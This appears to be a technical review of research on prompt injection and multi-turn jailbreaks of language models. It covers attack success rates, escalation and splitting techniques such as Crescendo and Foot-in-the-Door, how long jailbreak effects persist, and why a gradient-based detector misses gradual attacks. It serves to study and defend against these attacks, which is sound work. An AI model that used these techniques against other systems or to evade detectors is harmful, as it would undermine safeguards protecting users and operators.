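The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Sol figures in October 2026, and the ones given here come from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. VentureBeat reported the browser results from Anthropic's May 2026 system card, and Digital Applied (2026) reported the coding results from the June 2026 card.

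Direct injection hardly ever works on OpenAI's models in these tests, but indirect injection still works about once in 35 attempts on GPT-6 Sol. The indirect rate matters more for an assistant that reads email. It fell by about a quarter from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, assuming OpenAI kept the test the same.

In Anthropic's browser test, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from nearly a third of attempts to 1 in 200, without changing the model. An application that calls the model without equivalent protection could have a success rate much closer to a third.

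These numbers are not a sound basis for comparing the two companies, because their tests use different attackers, tasks and safeguards. OpenAI's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, came from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in the company's own test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. Two system cards from the same company may also use different tests. For GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI tested only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

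These figures also may not hold for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, six weeks after the GPT-6 Sol figures. OpenAI had already described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs of work, but resistance to injection may not have improved as much.

### One attempt and many

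A low rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, so this formula can be badly wrong in either direction.

The main reason is that some targets are harder than others. Suppose a tester reports an average of 2% over many scenarios. If every scenario has a 2% chance of breaking each time, about 64% of them will break within 50 attempts. But if one scenario in 50 always breaks and the other 49 never do, the average is also 2%, and further attempts gain the attacker nothing. In general, the share of scenarios that break within *n* attempts is

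$$P_n=1-\mathbb{E}_i\big[(1-p_i)^n\big]$$

where *pᵢ* is the chance of success per attempt in scenario *i*. This is never higher than the figure the simple formula gives for the average chance, and the more the scenarios differ, the further below it falls.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a large gap of this kind. According to VentureBeat, a single injection attempt on a system that the model operated through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight and been close to 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so attacks evidently almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%, which is much less protection against a persistent attacker than the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 might suggest.

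In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. VentureBeat describes this as the same attack moved to another system, but the graphical test also used extended thinking, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. Still, the coding result alone would have given a very wrong idea of how the model behaved elsewhere.

Attempts can also depend on each other in other ways. An attacker who resends a failed text with small changes is likely to fail again for the same reason. If the application always picks the model's most probable reply, an exact copy will normally get the same answer. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a much higher chance of success on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Defenders can also respond between attempts, for example by suspending an account after several suspicious messages.

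An attacker can also send one email to many people. At an average success rate of 2%, one who reaches 10,000 assistants can expect about 200 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The actual number could be far from 200 if all 10,000 people use the same product. Their assistants would share a model, a system prompt and a set of safeguards, so the email might work on a large share of them or on almost none. A patch to that product could stop the email everywhere at once, but an email that works might succeed thousands of times before the patch arrives.

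## Attacks spread over several turns

A multi-turn attack pursues one goal over several messages in the same conversation. An attacker chatting directly with a model might open with harmless questions, read the replies, and ask for what they really want a few messages later. Nearly all the published experiments on multi-turn attacks involve jailbreaks.

A conversation could help the attacker in two ways. The earlier turns are part of the context, so they may change how the model judges the final request. The attacker can also learn from the model's replies what to try next. If the context matters more, developers need to train models to judge a request the same way after a long build-up as at the start. If the information from the replies matters more, an attacker could use it to write one effective message and send it in a new conversation, where a defence that watches for long build-ups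 would miss it.

### What counts as a multi-turn attack

In a multi-turn attack, the model's reply *r* at turn *t* depends on everything both sides have written so far:

$$r_t\sim M(\,\cdot\mid q_1,r_1,\ldots,q_{t-1},r_{t-1},q_t)$$

where *M* is the model and the *q*s are the attacker's messages. Someone who sends 50 versions of a message in 50 new conversations is making repeated attempts, because each reply depends only on the one message before it.

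Automated attack tools may rewrite a message that the model refused, go back to an earlier turn, or start again with a different plan. The transcript of a successful attack then shows only the branch that worked, so a three-turn conversation may have taken several dozen messages to produce.

An attacker can also use structural spoofing in a single message by inventing an entire dialogue, including replies the model never gave. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Siyuan Li, Aodu Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) excludes this technique from its survey, which generally requires at least two messages from the attacker and the model's real replies to them.

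An attack is persistent if it still affects later replies after the attacker has stopped, whereas in a multi-turn attack the attacker keeps working towards the goal.

### Escalation, splitting and commitment

Siyuan Li and colleagues found 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, and many of them belong to one of three published categories.

The best-known category is gradual escalation. Its standard example is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced. The conversation starts with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden content in steps that each seem to follow from the last, and no single message has to look alarming.

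In another type of attack, the attacker splits a goal into parts that look harmless separately, asks for each one, then combines the answers or gets the model to combine them. The attacker can make these requests in one conversation or spread them over several, in which case no single conversation contains the whole goal.

Incremental commitment is based on the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request tend to agree to a larger one. A method called Foot-in-the-Door applies this to models. In a transcript, it can look just like escalation, since both move from mild requests to serious ones. The two differ mainly in how their inventors explain them.

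Methods often fit more than one category, so classifying them takes judgement. Two reviewers classified the 45 methods for Siyuan Li and colleagues, using a broader scheme that allowed several labels per method, and initially agreed on 40 of them.

### Evidence that conversation helps

Much of the early interest came from a 2024 study by Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and colleagues, who had people attack defended models over several turns. According to *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the study produced 537 successful conversations from dozens of professional sessions. Against a defence called Cygnet, the human attackers succeeded 70.4% of the time, while automated single-message attacks such as AutoDAN never succeeded.

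That gap is enormous, but the multi-turn attackers were skilled people, while the single-message attackers were programs. A skilled person limited to one message per conversation might also have beaten the programs. The study is good evidence that automated tests had made the defences look much safer than they were, but weaker evidence that the extra turns caused the gap.

The 537 conversations became a standard test set, though a small one. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger set of 10,389 scripted attacks, each two to six messages long, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Their success rates were up to 54 percentage points higher than those of the next-best multi-turn dataset on a small DeepSeek model, and up to 34.6 points higher on GPT-4.1-mini. For some categories of harm, models looked safe in single-message tests but were much more vulnerable in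 conversations.

The success rates are high partly because Song and colleagues tried candidate attacks on several models and kept the ones that worked. Their starting collection was also multi-turn but succeeded only 10.8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the later improvement must have come from better writing and selection of attacks. The comparison with single messages is also weak, because the generator was trained to write conversations and no generator with similar training wrote the single-message versions.

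Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before the Script, Set the Stage* that multi-turn attacks exploit an "evolving interaction state" that a single prompt can't use. Their method keeps up a consistent background situation for as many as four turns. Across six models, it succeeded on an average of 79.2% of 80 harmful requests, compared with 15.7% for Crescendo. Its success rate on GPT-5.1 was 58.8%.

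Their own results don't fit this explanation very well. When they removed parts of the method, the way it framed the request mattered more than the continuing background. Many of the successes can't have depended on earlier turns at all. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, every request succeeded after an average of 1.74 messages. If a share *f* succeeded on the first message and all the others took at least two, then

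$$1.74\ \ge\ f+2(1-f),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f\ge 0.26$$

At least a quarter of those attacks were therefore single messages.

The paper also calls its method efficient, averaging 2.46 messages per request. That average counts only the messages in the conversation the search finally chose, but the search could try up to 24 candidate plans per request, with up to four messages in each. DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote the attacks and scored the replies, so the search may also have found conversations that suited this particular judge.

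### Escalation against repeated asking

Siyuan Li and colleagues ran an experiment that deals with the length of the conversation more directly. They put the same harmful requests to four models in three ways. They asked outright, they repeated a refused request several times with slight rewording, or they used Foot-in-the-Door to build up to it. The second and third conditions had similar numbers of turns. (They call the second "persistence", which is not how the term is used here.)

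| Model | Asked outright | Asked repeatedly | Built up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

The best evidence here that context matters is that repeating the request added 2 to 6 percentage points, while building up to it added 39 to 62. A longer conversation evidently doesn't by itself weaken a model's resistance, but the content of the earlier turns makes a large difference.

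A second experiment, on seven older open models, gives weaker support for the same conclusion. On every model, an escalating sequence did at least as well as the same number of turns in random order or with only mild questions. But on the two Vicuna models, mild questions did just as well.

The measured size of the effect depends heavily on who decides whether an attack has succeeded. A model that has drifted along with a conversation may give a cooperative, on-topic reply that contains little harmful detail, which a lenient judge would count as a success. A later comparison of five attacks found that results for Foot-in-the-Door are especially sensitive to the choice of judge.

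### What happens when budgets and judges are the same

Researchers who develop multi-turn attacks usually test them under their own conditions. One method may send 50 messages per request and another ten, and each has its own judge. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published attacks on the same 159 harmful behaviours and varied these conditions separately.

Results for Chain of Attack, which plans its messages in advance and can backtrack when they fail, depend heavily on the test conditions. In its original configuration, with up to 50 interactions per behaviour, it succeeded on 81.1% of the behaviours on GPT-5, according to its own judge. Zhang and colleagues then limited it to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

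| Budget | Its own judge | Three judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 interactions | 81.1% (129 behaviours) | 20.8% (33) |
| Up to 10 interactions | 45.9% (73) | 11.3% (18) |

The smaller budget and the stricter judging together cut the number of successes from 129 to 18. The stricter judging had the larger effect. The three judges confirmed about a quarter of the claimed successes under either budget, 33 of 129 with the larger and 18 of 73 with the smaller. The larger budget produced more confirmed successes as well as more doubtful ones.

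The 20.8% may be somewhat too low. When three judges must agree, one overly strict judge can exclude a real success. An attack also normally stops once its own judge rates it successful, so a lenient judge may have ended some conversations that would have produced something worse. Chain of Attack might do better with a stricter judge guiding it.

The same restrictions reordered all five attacks on GPT-5.

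| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moved from last place to second, though it did not improve. Limiting its budget hardly affected it, and its own judge was already fairly strict. Foot-in-the-Door fell from second to last, mostly because of stricter judging. On GPT-4o, with the larger budget, its success rate dropped from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. X-Teaming started at almost the same rate, 87.9%, but dropped only to 72.6%.

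This casts some doubt on the experiment by Siyuan Li and colleagues, in which Foot-in-the-Door reached 71% on GPT-4o. A stricter judge would probably lower that figure a lot. It would also lower the figures for asking outright and asking repeatedly, so building up to a request could still work better than either, but it is unclear how much better.

Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, so their results can't show whether a conversation works better than a single message. They do show that a high published success rate may be due more to the number of messages and the choice of judge than to anything about conversation.

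One finding by Zhang and colleagues does favour conversation. They swapped individual parts between attacks and found that the part that writes the messages mattered most. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which led on all four models under the strict conditions, write each message after seeing the model's previous reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. The researchers suggest that the first two make better use of the replies, which would be the information benefit of a conversation. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison covers only five attacks and they also differ in other ways.

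Researchers have also tested whether an attacker needs many strategies. X-Teaming generates a pool of different plans and tries a new one in each run. Crescendo uses one fixed strategy, but the model writing its messages produces a different conversation each time. When the rest of the attack was kept the same, Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. One strategy can therefore produce enough variety to match a pool of plans if a capable model writes the messages, so the number of named strategies in a testing tool is a poor guide to how thoroughly it tests.

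### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Researchers can also start with a successful conversation and take parts of it away. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation where the model wrote new replies. They looked for the smallest number of final messages that recovered the original result:

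$$H=\min\{k:\tilde v_k\ge v-\varepsilon\}$$

Here *v* is the harm score of the full conversation, ṽₖ is the score from its last *k* messages, and ε is a small permitted drop. Dividing *H* by the original number of messages gives the share of the conversation that was needed.

In 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the average share of messages needed was 0.51, or between two and three out of five. Two-turn attacks are easier to interpret because the share can only be 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for a second tool, TROJail, which means the final message worked alone in 54% of X-Teaming's two-turn attacks and 64% of TROJail's.

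The measure tends to slightly underestimate the sequence length an attack needs, because it takes the shortest sequence that works, and each length tried gives the model another chance to produce a harmful reply by luck.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took successful attacks, deleted one earlier message and its reply at a time, and had the model answer the final message again. The new reply was safe for 47.1% of the deleted turns and still harmful for the rest.

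Neither percentage is exact. A second reply can be safe by chance even when nothing is missing, so some of the 47.1% is probably due to chance. On the other hand, two turns may have the same effect. Deleting either one would then leave the attack working, so both would look unnecessary even though deleting both would break it.

Both experiments suggest that successful conversations contain a lot of padding, but that many attacks still need some of the earlier conversation. They provide less evidence about how the attacker found the final messages. Wei, Lee and Erichson point out that a turn that isn't needed on replay may still have helped the attacker originally, who could have needed the model's reply to work out what to ask next.

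### Putting the conversation into one message

Ha and colleagues removed the model's replies from the 537 human conversations and combined the attacker's messages from each into a single message, using three fixed formats. They compared the results with those of the original conversations on four models. They counted an attack as successful if the reply scored at least 0.25 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, a threshold they chose to match human judgements.

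| Model | Conversation | One message, average of three formats | One message, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% |

Averaged across the three formats, the single message did better than the conversation on two models and worse on two. On Llama-3-70B, each format did worse than the conversation. The paper's headline result, in the last column, puts the single message ahead on every model, by up to 17.5 points. That column counts the most harmful of three replies to the single message, while the conversation is tried only once, so the average is a fairer comparison.

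The conversations do better under a stricter standard that counts only replies with the maximum harm score. They beat the single messages in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and format. On GPT-4o mini, for instance, 31.7% of the conversations reached the maximum, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the single messages. Compression seems to keep most of the attacks working while making the worst replies less common.

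Most of the effect therefore remains without the model's own replies, which is hard to explain if the attack depends on the model having already complied with something. But the experiment kept the attacker's earlier messages, so it doesn't show that the build-up is unnecessary. The results also varied by tactic. Some tactics, such as adding irrelevant instructions as a distraction, worked better in one message, while one that builds on the model's own refusal seemed to need a real exchange.

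The comparison may slightly understate how well multi-turn attacks work. The people who wrote the messages were responding to the model they were attacking, and a fixed script can't adapt to a different model's replies. People also had to hold the 537 conversations before anyone could compress them.

### Attacks that succeed at the start

If the conversation itself were the main reason attacks succeed, they should succeed more often in later rounds. *ADVERSA*, the small test in which a model attacked three leading models, recorded the result of each round in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four attacks succeeded, three of them in the first round.

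The fourth attack succeeded in round two. GPT-5.2 had refused outright, and the attacking model then gave a different purpose for the same request. This is the only one of the four attacks in which an earlier turn could have helped.

In the other 11 conversations, the models' scores varied at first, then settled into refusal by rounds six to ten. This fits the small gain that Siyuan Li and colleagues measured from repeated asking, and it may mean that persistence makes models more likely to refuse.

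It was a weak test of skilled multi-turn attacks, though, because the attacking model had learned from single-message examples. In longer trial runs, it lost track of its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the other model for its thoughtful insights, so it was unlikely to develop an attack gradually over a long conversation.

The attacking model that Feng and colleagues trained also succeeded mostly in the early turns. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 67.2% of 543 requests in the first turn, 78.3% by the second and 79.7% by the third. About 84% of the successes by turn three needed only one message. The second turn succeeded on about a third of the requests that had failed in the first, but the third added only 1.4 percentage points. Any later turns in a successful conversation come after the attack has already worked.

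Reports of multi-turn attacks would be easier to interpret if they always gave success rates by turn, as these two do. A rate of 80% "within five turns" could describe an attack that needs several turns or one whose successes nearly all come on the first turn.

### Detecting an attack in a conversation

Many detectors examine one prompt at a time, so they can miss a multi-turn attack in which no single prompt looks harmful. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested whether one such detector, GradSafe, still works on dialogue.

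GradSafe pairs a prompt with a short agreeing reply. It then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's internal weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector scores a prompt *x* by how closely its gradient lines up with the average for known harmful ones:

$$S(x)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x),\,g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

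where *L* measures how unlikely the agreeing reply is and *g* is the average harmful direction. To apply this to a conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored every run of *W* consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They left out the model's replies, because they wanted to stop an attack before the model answered.

They measured performance as the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacks were the 537 human conversations, and the model was Llama-3.1-8B. Performance was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations that another model had written, on subjects such as cooking and travel, and 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chat logs.

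In practice, the detector did worse than that drop suggests. A developer has to choose a threshold score above which the detector raises an alarm. With the threshold that suited the artificial conversations, it flagged more than 90% of the harmless real ones, which would make the product unusable.

Length probably explains part of this, since the artificial conversations were mostly two turns long and the real ones were often much longer. Because the detector keeps the highest score in a conversation, every extra message adds a chance of a false alarm. If each harmless message had an independent 10% chance of crossing the threshold, the detector would flag 19% of two-message conversations and 88% of twenty-message ones. Real users also write about violent, emotional and otherwise sensitive subjects, which the artificial conversations avoided.

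Sheta and colleagues found that, on real conversations, a detector worked best when it scored each message separately. Its performance fell when it scored two messages at a time and kept falling as they added more. They attribute this to harmless messages diluting the signal from the harmful one.

Scoring each message separately works only if one of the messages is recognisably harmful. The human attacks often contained such a message, but Crescendo is designed to avoid one. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, this method gave 0.50, no better than guessing. With longer runs of messages, the attacks looked less suspicious than ordinary conversations.

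Another figure in the paper shows how much the build-up hides. Sheta and colleagues also had 51 failed runs for which only the plain harmful request survived. Adding these to the 149 attacks raised the score from 0.502 to 0.586. Since the measure is an average over attacks, the plain requests alone must have scored

$$\frac{200\times0.586-149\times0.502}{51}\approx0.83$$

So the detector recognised many harmful goals when someone stated them openly, but missed similar goals when Crescendo approached them gradually. Crescendo had not been adapted to this detector.

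The results also depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector did little better than guessing even on the human attacks, and it worked best, instead of worst, when it read the whole conversation. So a developer can't assume that a setting that works on one model will work on another.

Siyuan Li and colleagues argue that defenders need to examine conversations at the level where the attacker's goal becomes visible. That may be a single message, a whole conversation, or several linked conversations if the attacker has split the goal between them. The GradSafe results show that giving a detector more of the conversation isn't enough if it still looks for the features of a single harmful prompt. It would need to learn from whole conversations, probably including the model's replies, since much of the harmful content in an escalating attack first appears there.

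A monitor of this kind could act before the conversation ends. Siyuan Li and colleagues suggest updating a risk estimate after each turn and sending the conversation for review once the estimate crosses a threshold. Linking separate conversations is harder, because each one may look ordinary. Li and colleagues tested only attacks within a single conversation, so they didn't measure how well a defender could link several.

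## Whether an attack's effect lasts into later turns

Suppose an injected instruction in an email makes an assistant forward the sales figures. The user doesn't notice, and three turns later asks for a summary of next year's budget. If the assistant forwards the budget too, without a new attack, the first attack is still working.

An attack's effect can last into later turns because the attacker's email and the assistant's reply to it both stay in the context. The email might contain an instruction that applies to later turns, or the model might treat its earlier compliance as a precedent, although this is against OpenAI's rules. The difference matters for cleaning up after the attack, because deleting the email from the history would remove the instruction but leave the precedent in place. Starting a new conversation removes both, unless the application has saved something to memory.

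### Persistence as a conditional rate

Let *Aₜ* be 1 if the reply at turn *t* shows the attack's effect and 0 if it doesn't. Persistence over *k* turns is the chance that a later reply is still affected, given that the earlier one was and that the attacker has done nothing since:

$$\rho_k=\Pr(A_{t+k}=1\mid A_t=1)$$

As with transfer, this rate means little without a baseline. If a model answers 30% of a set of harmful questions without any attack, the measured persistence will be about 30% even if the attack had no effect.

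A tester therefore needs two controls. One is the same later question in a new conversation, without the attack. The other is the same question after a harmless conversation of equal length, because a long conversation can change a model's replies by itself. The part of the rate that the attack explains is then

$$\Delta_k=\rho_k-\Pr(A_{t+k}=1\mid\text{harmless conversation of equal length})$$

Counting only cases where *Aₜ* = 1 can also bias the result. If an attack succeeds mostly with mild requests, and the later questions are on the same mild topics, the later replies will look affected even if the attack has no lasting effect. Drawing the later questions at random avoids this. With more work, a tester could also keep the attacker's text but replace the model's compliant reply with a refusal, which would show whether the text or the reply causes the effect.

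Most multi-turn experiments can't supply any of these numbers, because they stop too early. *ADVERSA*, for example, ended each conversation at the first success.

### Unrelated questions after a jailbreak

In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used four published jailbreaks to ask 15 models each of 320 harmful questions from HarmBench. Fourteen of the models were open, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, and one was commercial, Claude 3 Sonnet. They then continued the conversation with a second harmful question that had no attack attached.

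In one version, the second question was unrelated to the first. The researchers followed each opening with ten such questions, whether or not the first attack had worked, for a total of 3,200 per model and attack. Averaged over the 15 models, 20% to 29% of the follow-ups succeeded, depending on the jailbreak used in the first turn. The rate varied widely between models. After the optimised-suffix attack of Zou, Wang and colleagues, it was 3.8% on Llama 2 7B and 66.4% on Zephyr.

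These figures aren't yet persistence, because they mix conversations in which the first attack worked with conversations in which it failed. But the paper gives enough to separate them. It reports how often the first attack worked (*s₁*), how often the follow-ups worked overall (*s₂*), and how often they worked after a failed first attack (*b*). The rate after a successful one is then

$$\rho_1=\frac{s_2-(1-s_1)\,b}{s_1}$$

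*b* must be a share of only the follow-ups after a failure, though the paper's wording leaves this unclear. For Claude 3 Sonnet under a different attack, *b* is 2.57% and the overall rate is 2.56%. If *b* were a share of all follow-ups, it couldn't be higher than the overall rate.

The table applies the formula to the suffix attack.

| Model | First attack worked | Follow-ups worked, overall | After a failed attack | After a successful attack (calculated) |
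|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 10.5% | 7.1% | 28% |
| Vicuna 7B | 61.9% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% | 40.1% | 11.5% | 54% |
| Zephyr 7B | 68.8% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 85% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.6% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 74% |
| Average of all 15 | 46.1% | 21.1% | 9.1% | 37% |

On all 15 models, a plain harmful question succeeded more often after a successful attack than after a failed one, usually at least twice as often. After a successful attack, it succeeded nearly as often on average as the attacked question in the first turn (37% against 46%). The follow-ups were other questions from the same benchmark, so if the researchers drew them at random, neither group should have had easier ones. The Claude figure is uncertain because only 18 of the 320 first attacks worked, but the pattern holds without it.

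So the first turn does seem to affect the second. It is harder to tell whether successful attacks raise the answer rate, failed attacks lower it, or both, because the paper has no control that asks the same questions without an earlier attack. Suppose Zephyr would answer 60% of them in a new conversation. Then a successful attack would have raised the rate to 85%, and a failed one would have lowered it to 25%. If Zephyr would answer 85% anyway, successful attacks would have had no effect, and the whole gap would come from failed attacks making the model less likely to answer.

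A refusal can outlast the request that caused it. In *The Violation State* (2026), after receiving a request with a copyright problem, a chat interface refused 117 of 120 later attempts to generate an image in the same conversations. The refusal rate was 97.5% within two minutes and 96.4% after more than five minutes, and the longest run covered six turns. The refusals stopped only when a new conversation was started. The paper infers that the system sets a flag for the session. If so, the cause may lie in the software around the model, and ordinary text models needn't behave the same way. The result is still a reason to take the second reading of the Zephyr numbers seriously.

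The attack text itself could also explain the gap between success and failure. A suffix strong enough to work on the first question is still in the context at the second, and may still affect the output regardless of the model's first reply.

Yang and colleagues also describe a "free lunch", meaning questions that the first-turn attack never got answered but that a follow-up did. This gain averaged 9% to 12% of the benchmark. However, the 3,200 follow-ups were drawn from 320 questions, so each question was asked in about ten different conversations and counted if any attempt succeeded. When the researchers raised the number of follow-ups per opening from 10 to 200 on two models, the gain nearly doubled, which is roughly what one would expect from asking each question twenty times as often. Asking each plain question ten times in new conversations would have shown how much of the gain came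 from repetition alone.

### Related questions after a jailbreak

In the other version of the experiment, the second question followed up on the first answer, for instance by asking for more detail or evidence, and the averages were 53% to 65%.

The researchers asked related questions only where the first attack had succeeded, since "tell me more" makes no sense after a refusal. The raw figures, in which an attack's effect persists two or three times as well for related questions as for unrelated ones, therefore exaggerate the difference. For the suffix attack, the fair comparison is between 55% for related questions and the calculated 37% for unrelated ones, which cuts the gap from 34 percentage points to 18.

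Some of the remaining 18 points may come from how the answers were judged. A classifier trained for HarmBench judged the unrelated answers. Claude 3 Sonnet rated the related ones from 1 to 5, with 3 or above counted as harmful. Its judgments agreed fairly well with human ones on 100 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it was instructed to count any answer to a copyright question as a violation. Copyright makes up 80 of the 320 questions, and one of the standard follow-ups in that category is about how to *prevent* infringement. Sensible advice on that would have raised the attack's success rate.

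The paper also cites an average harm score of about 4 as a sign that models readily go on producing harmful material. That average covers only replies already judged harmful, all of which scored 3, 4 or 5, so it could hardly have been far from 4.

Related questions are also hard to control for, because a follow-up such as "tell me more" makes no sense in an empty conversation. A tester could insert the same harmful first answer into a conversation without the attack text, and then ask the follow-up. If the model still continued, the topic and the existing answer would be enough to explain why.

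Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) report in *Harmful Prompt Laundering* that when a first attack had succeeded, a second message asking the model to refine its answer in the light of new information also succeeded more than 75% of the time on every model tested. GPT-4 judged the second answer more harmful than the first in over 75% of cases. This agrees with the results for the related questions in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, but both tests lack a version without the attack for comparison.

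### A third, fourth and fifth question

Yang and colleagues extended the suffix attack to five turns on two Llama 2 models.

| Model | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.8% | 78.3% | 80.2% | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.2% | 80.3% | 79.3% | 78.3% |

The jump after the second question probably reflects a change in which conversations the table counts, rather than a collapse in the model's resistance. The turn 2 figures cover all 3,200 follow-ups, while the later ones appear to cover only conversations in which the second question had already worked, about 120 for the 7B model. Those are the conversations in which the model's resistance was weakest. If a few openings thoroughly compromise a model and the rest have no effect, the rate will jump once the rest are excluded, even though no single conversation has got worse.

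Even so, compliance in this small group mostly continued for three more turns. The caption adds to the doubt because it names the set of related questions but calls the questions unrelated. If they were related, part of the jump comes from the questions being easier.

### Preferences, orders, personas and false facts

When a jailbreak's effect lasts into later turns, the model gives another answer it should have refused. Injected text can also have subtler lasting effects, such as a preference for one product. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) compared four kinds of injected content: a preference (always recommend Python), an order that overrides a policy, a persona or style of signing off, and a false fact (the capital of France is Lyon). Wang placed each in a conversation at turn 0, added turns on other subjects, and asked questions at intervals to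 test whether it still had an effect.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, with ten runs of each kind over ten turns. A second test used three other models, with five runs over twenty turns. The table shows how many runs were affected at the start and end.

| Injected content | Llama-3.1-8B, turn 0 → 10 | Qwen2.5-coder 3B and 7B (each), turn 0 → 20 | GPT-4o mini, turn 0 → 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 10/10 → 10/10 | 5/5 → 5/5 | 5/5 → 5/5 |
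| Order | 10/10 → 10/10 | 0/5 → 0/5 | 0/5 → 5/5 |
| Persona | 9/10 → 1/10 | 5/5 → 0/5 | 3/5 → 5/5 |
| False fact | 0/10 → 0/10 | 0/5 → 5/5 | 0/5 → 0/5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, preferences and orders lasted, the persona faded from 90% to 10%, and the model corrected the false fact every time. Only the result for preferences held on all four models. The persona also faded on the Qwen models but grew stronger on GPT-4o mini. The Qwen models ignored the order and came to accept the false fact, while GPT-4o mini followed the order and rejected the false fact.

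Three of the twelve results in the longer test (the paper's text gives four) go from no effect to an effect in every run. The conditional rate doesn't cover these, because no early reply was affected. They still matter to a defender, because a check right after the injection would have found nothing wrong. Wang doesn't explain the delay. The questions asked at the two points may have differed in how well they brought out the effect, and five runs are too few to rule that out.

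### How much ten runs out of ten can prove

Ten successes in ten runs sounds conclusive, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 100%. When every run succeeds, the lower limit of the interval that Wang used simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{n+z^2}=\frac{10}{10+1.96^2}\approx 0.72$$

With five runs, the interval's lower bound is 57%. The persona lasted in 1 of 10 runs, with an interval from 2% to 40%. Preferences clearly outlasted personas on Llama-3.1-8B, but the data are too limited to show whether a preference always lasts or lasts three times in four.

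These intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. Wang set the models to give their most probable reply, so the variation between runs comes mainly from the wording of the questions and the intervening turns. The paper lists two preferences, two orders and two personas, and the results could differ for another preference. One of the orders was to bypass safety guidelines, which a model might resist for reasons unrelated to time.

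Wang withdrew several significance tests that appeared in earlier versions of the paper, mostly because they couldn't be reproduced from the surviving data. The tests concerned other experiments, on general changes in behaviour and on what system logs record, so the persistence counts don't depend on them. The withdrawals are still a reason to trust the counts more than the paper's broad conclusions.

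The paper includes a partial no-attack control. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-8B showed the injected behaviour in none of 20 runs (four scenarios, five runs each) when the mechanism that introduced it was switched off. This makes it unlikely that the model would have recommended Python every time without the attack, although the control did not include a ten-turn conversation.

In Wang's tests, a keyword search counted 83% of the model's corrections of false facts as acceptances, because a reply such as "the capital is not Lyon" still contains the word "Lyon". For the persistence test, Wang used another language model to judge whether each reply adopted the claim or corrected it. Testers who search later turns for a planted phrase will make the same mistake if they don't check how the reply uses it.

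### Where the injected text sat

The paper describes three ways of placing the text: adding it to the system prompt, registering a tool that returns altered results, and setting up a rule triggered by certain keywords. It doesn't specify which one the persistence test used, though the meaning of the result depends on this.

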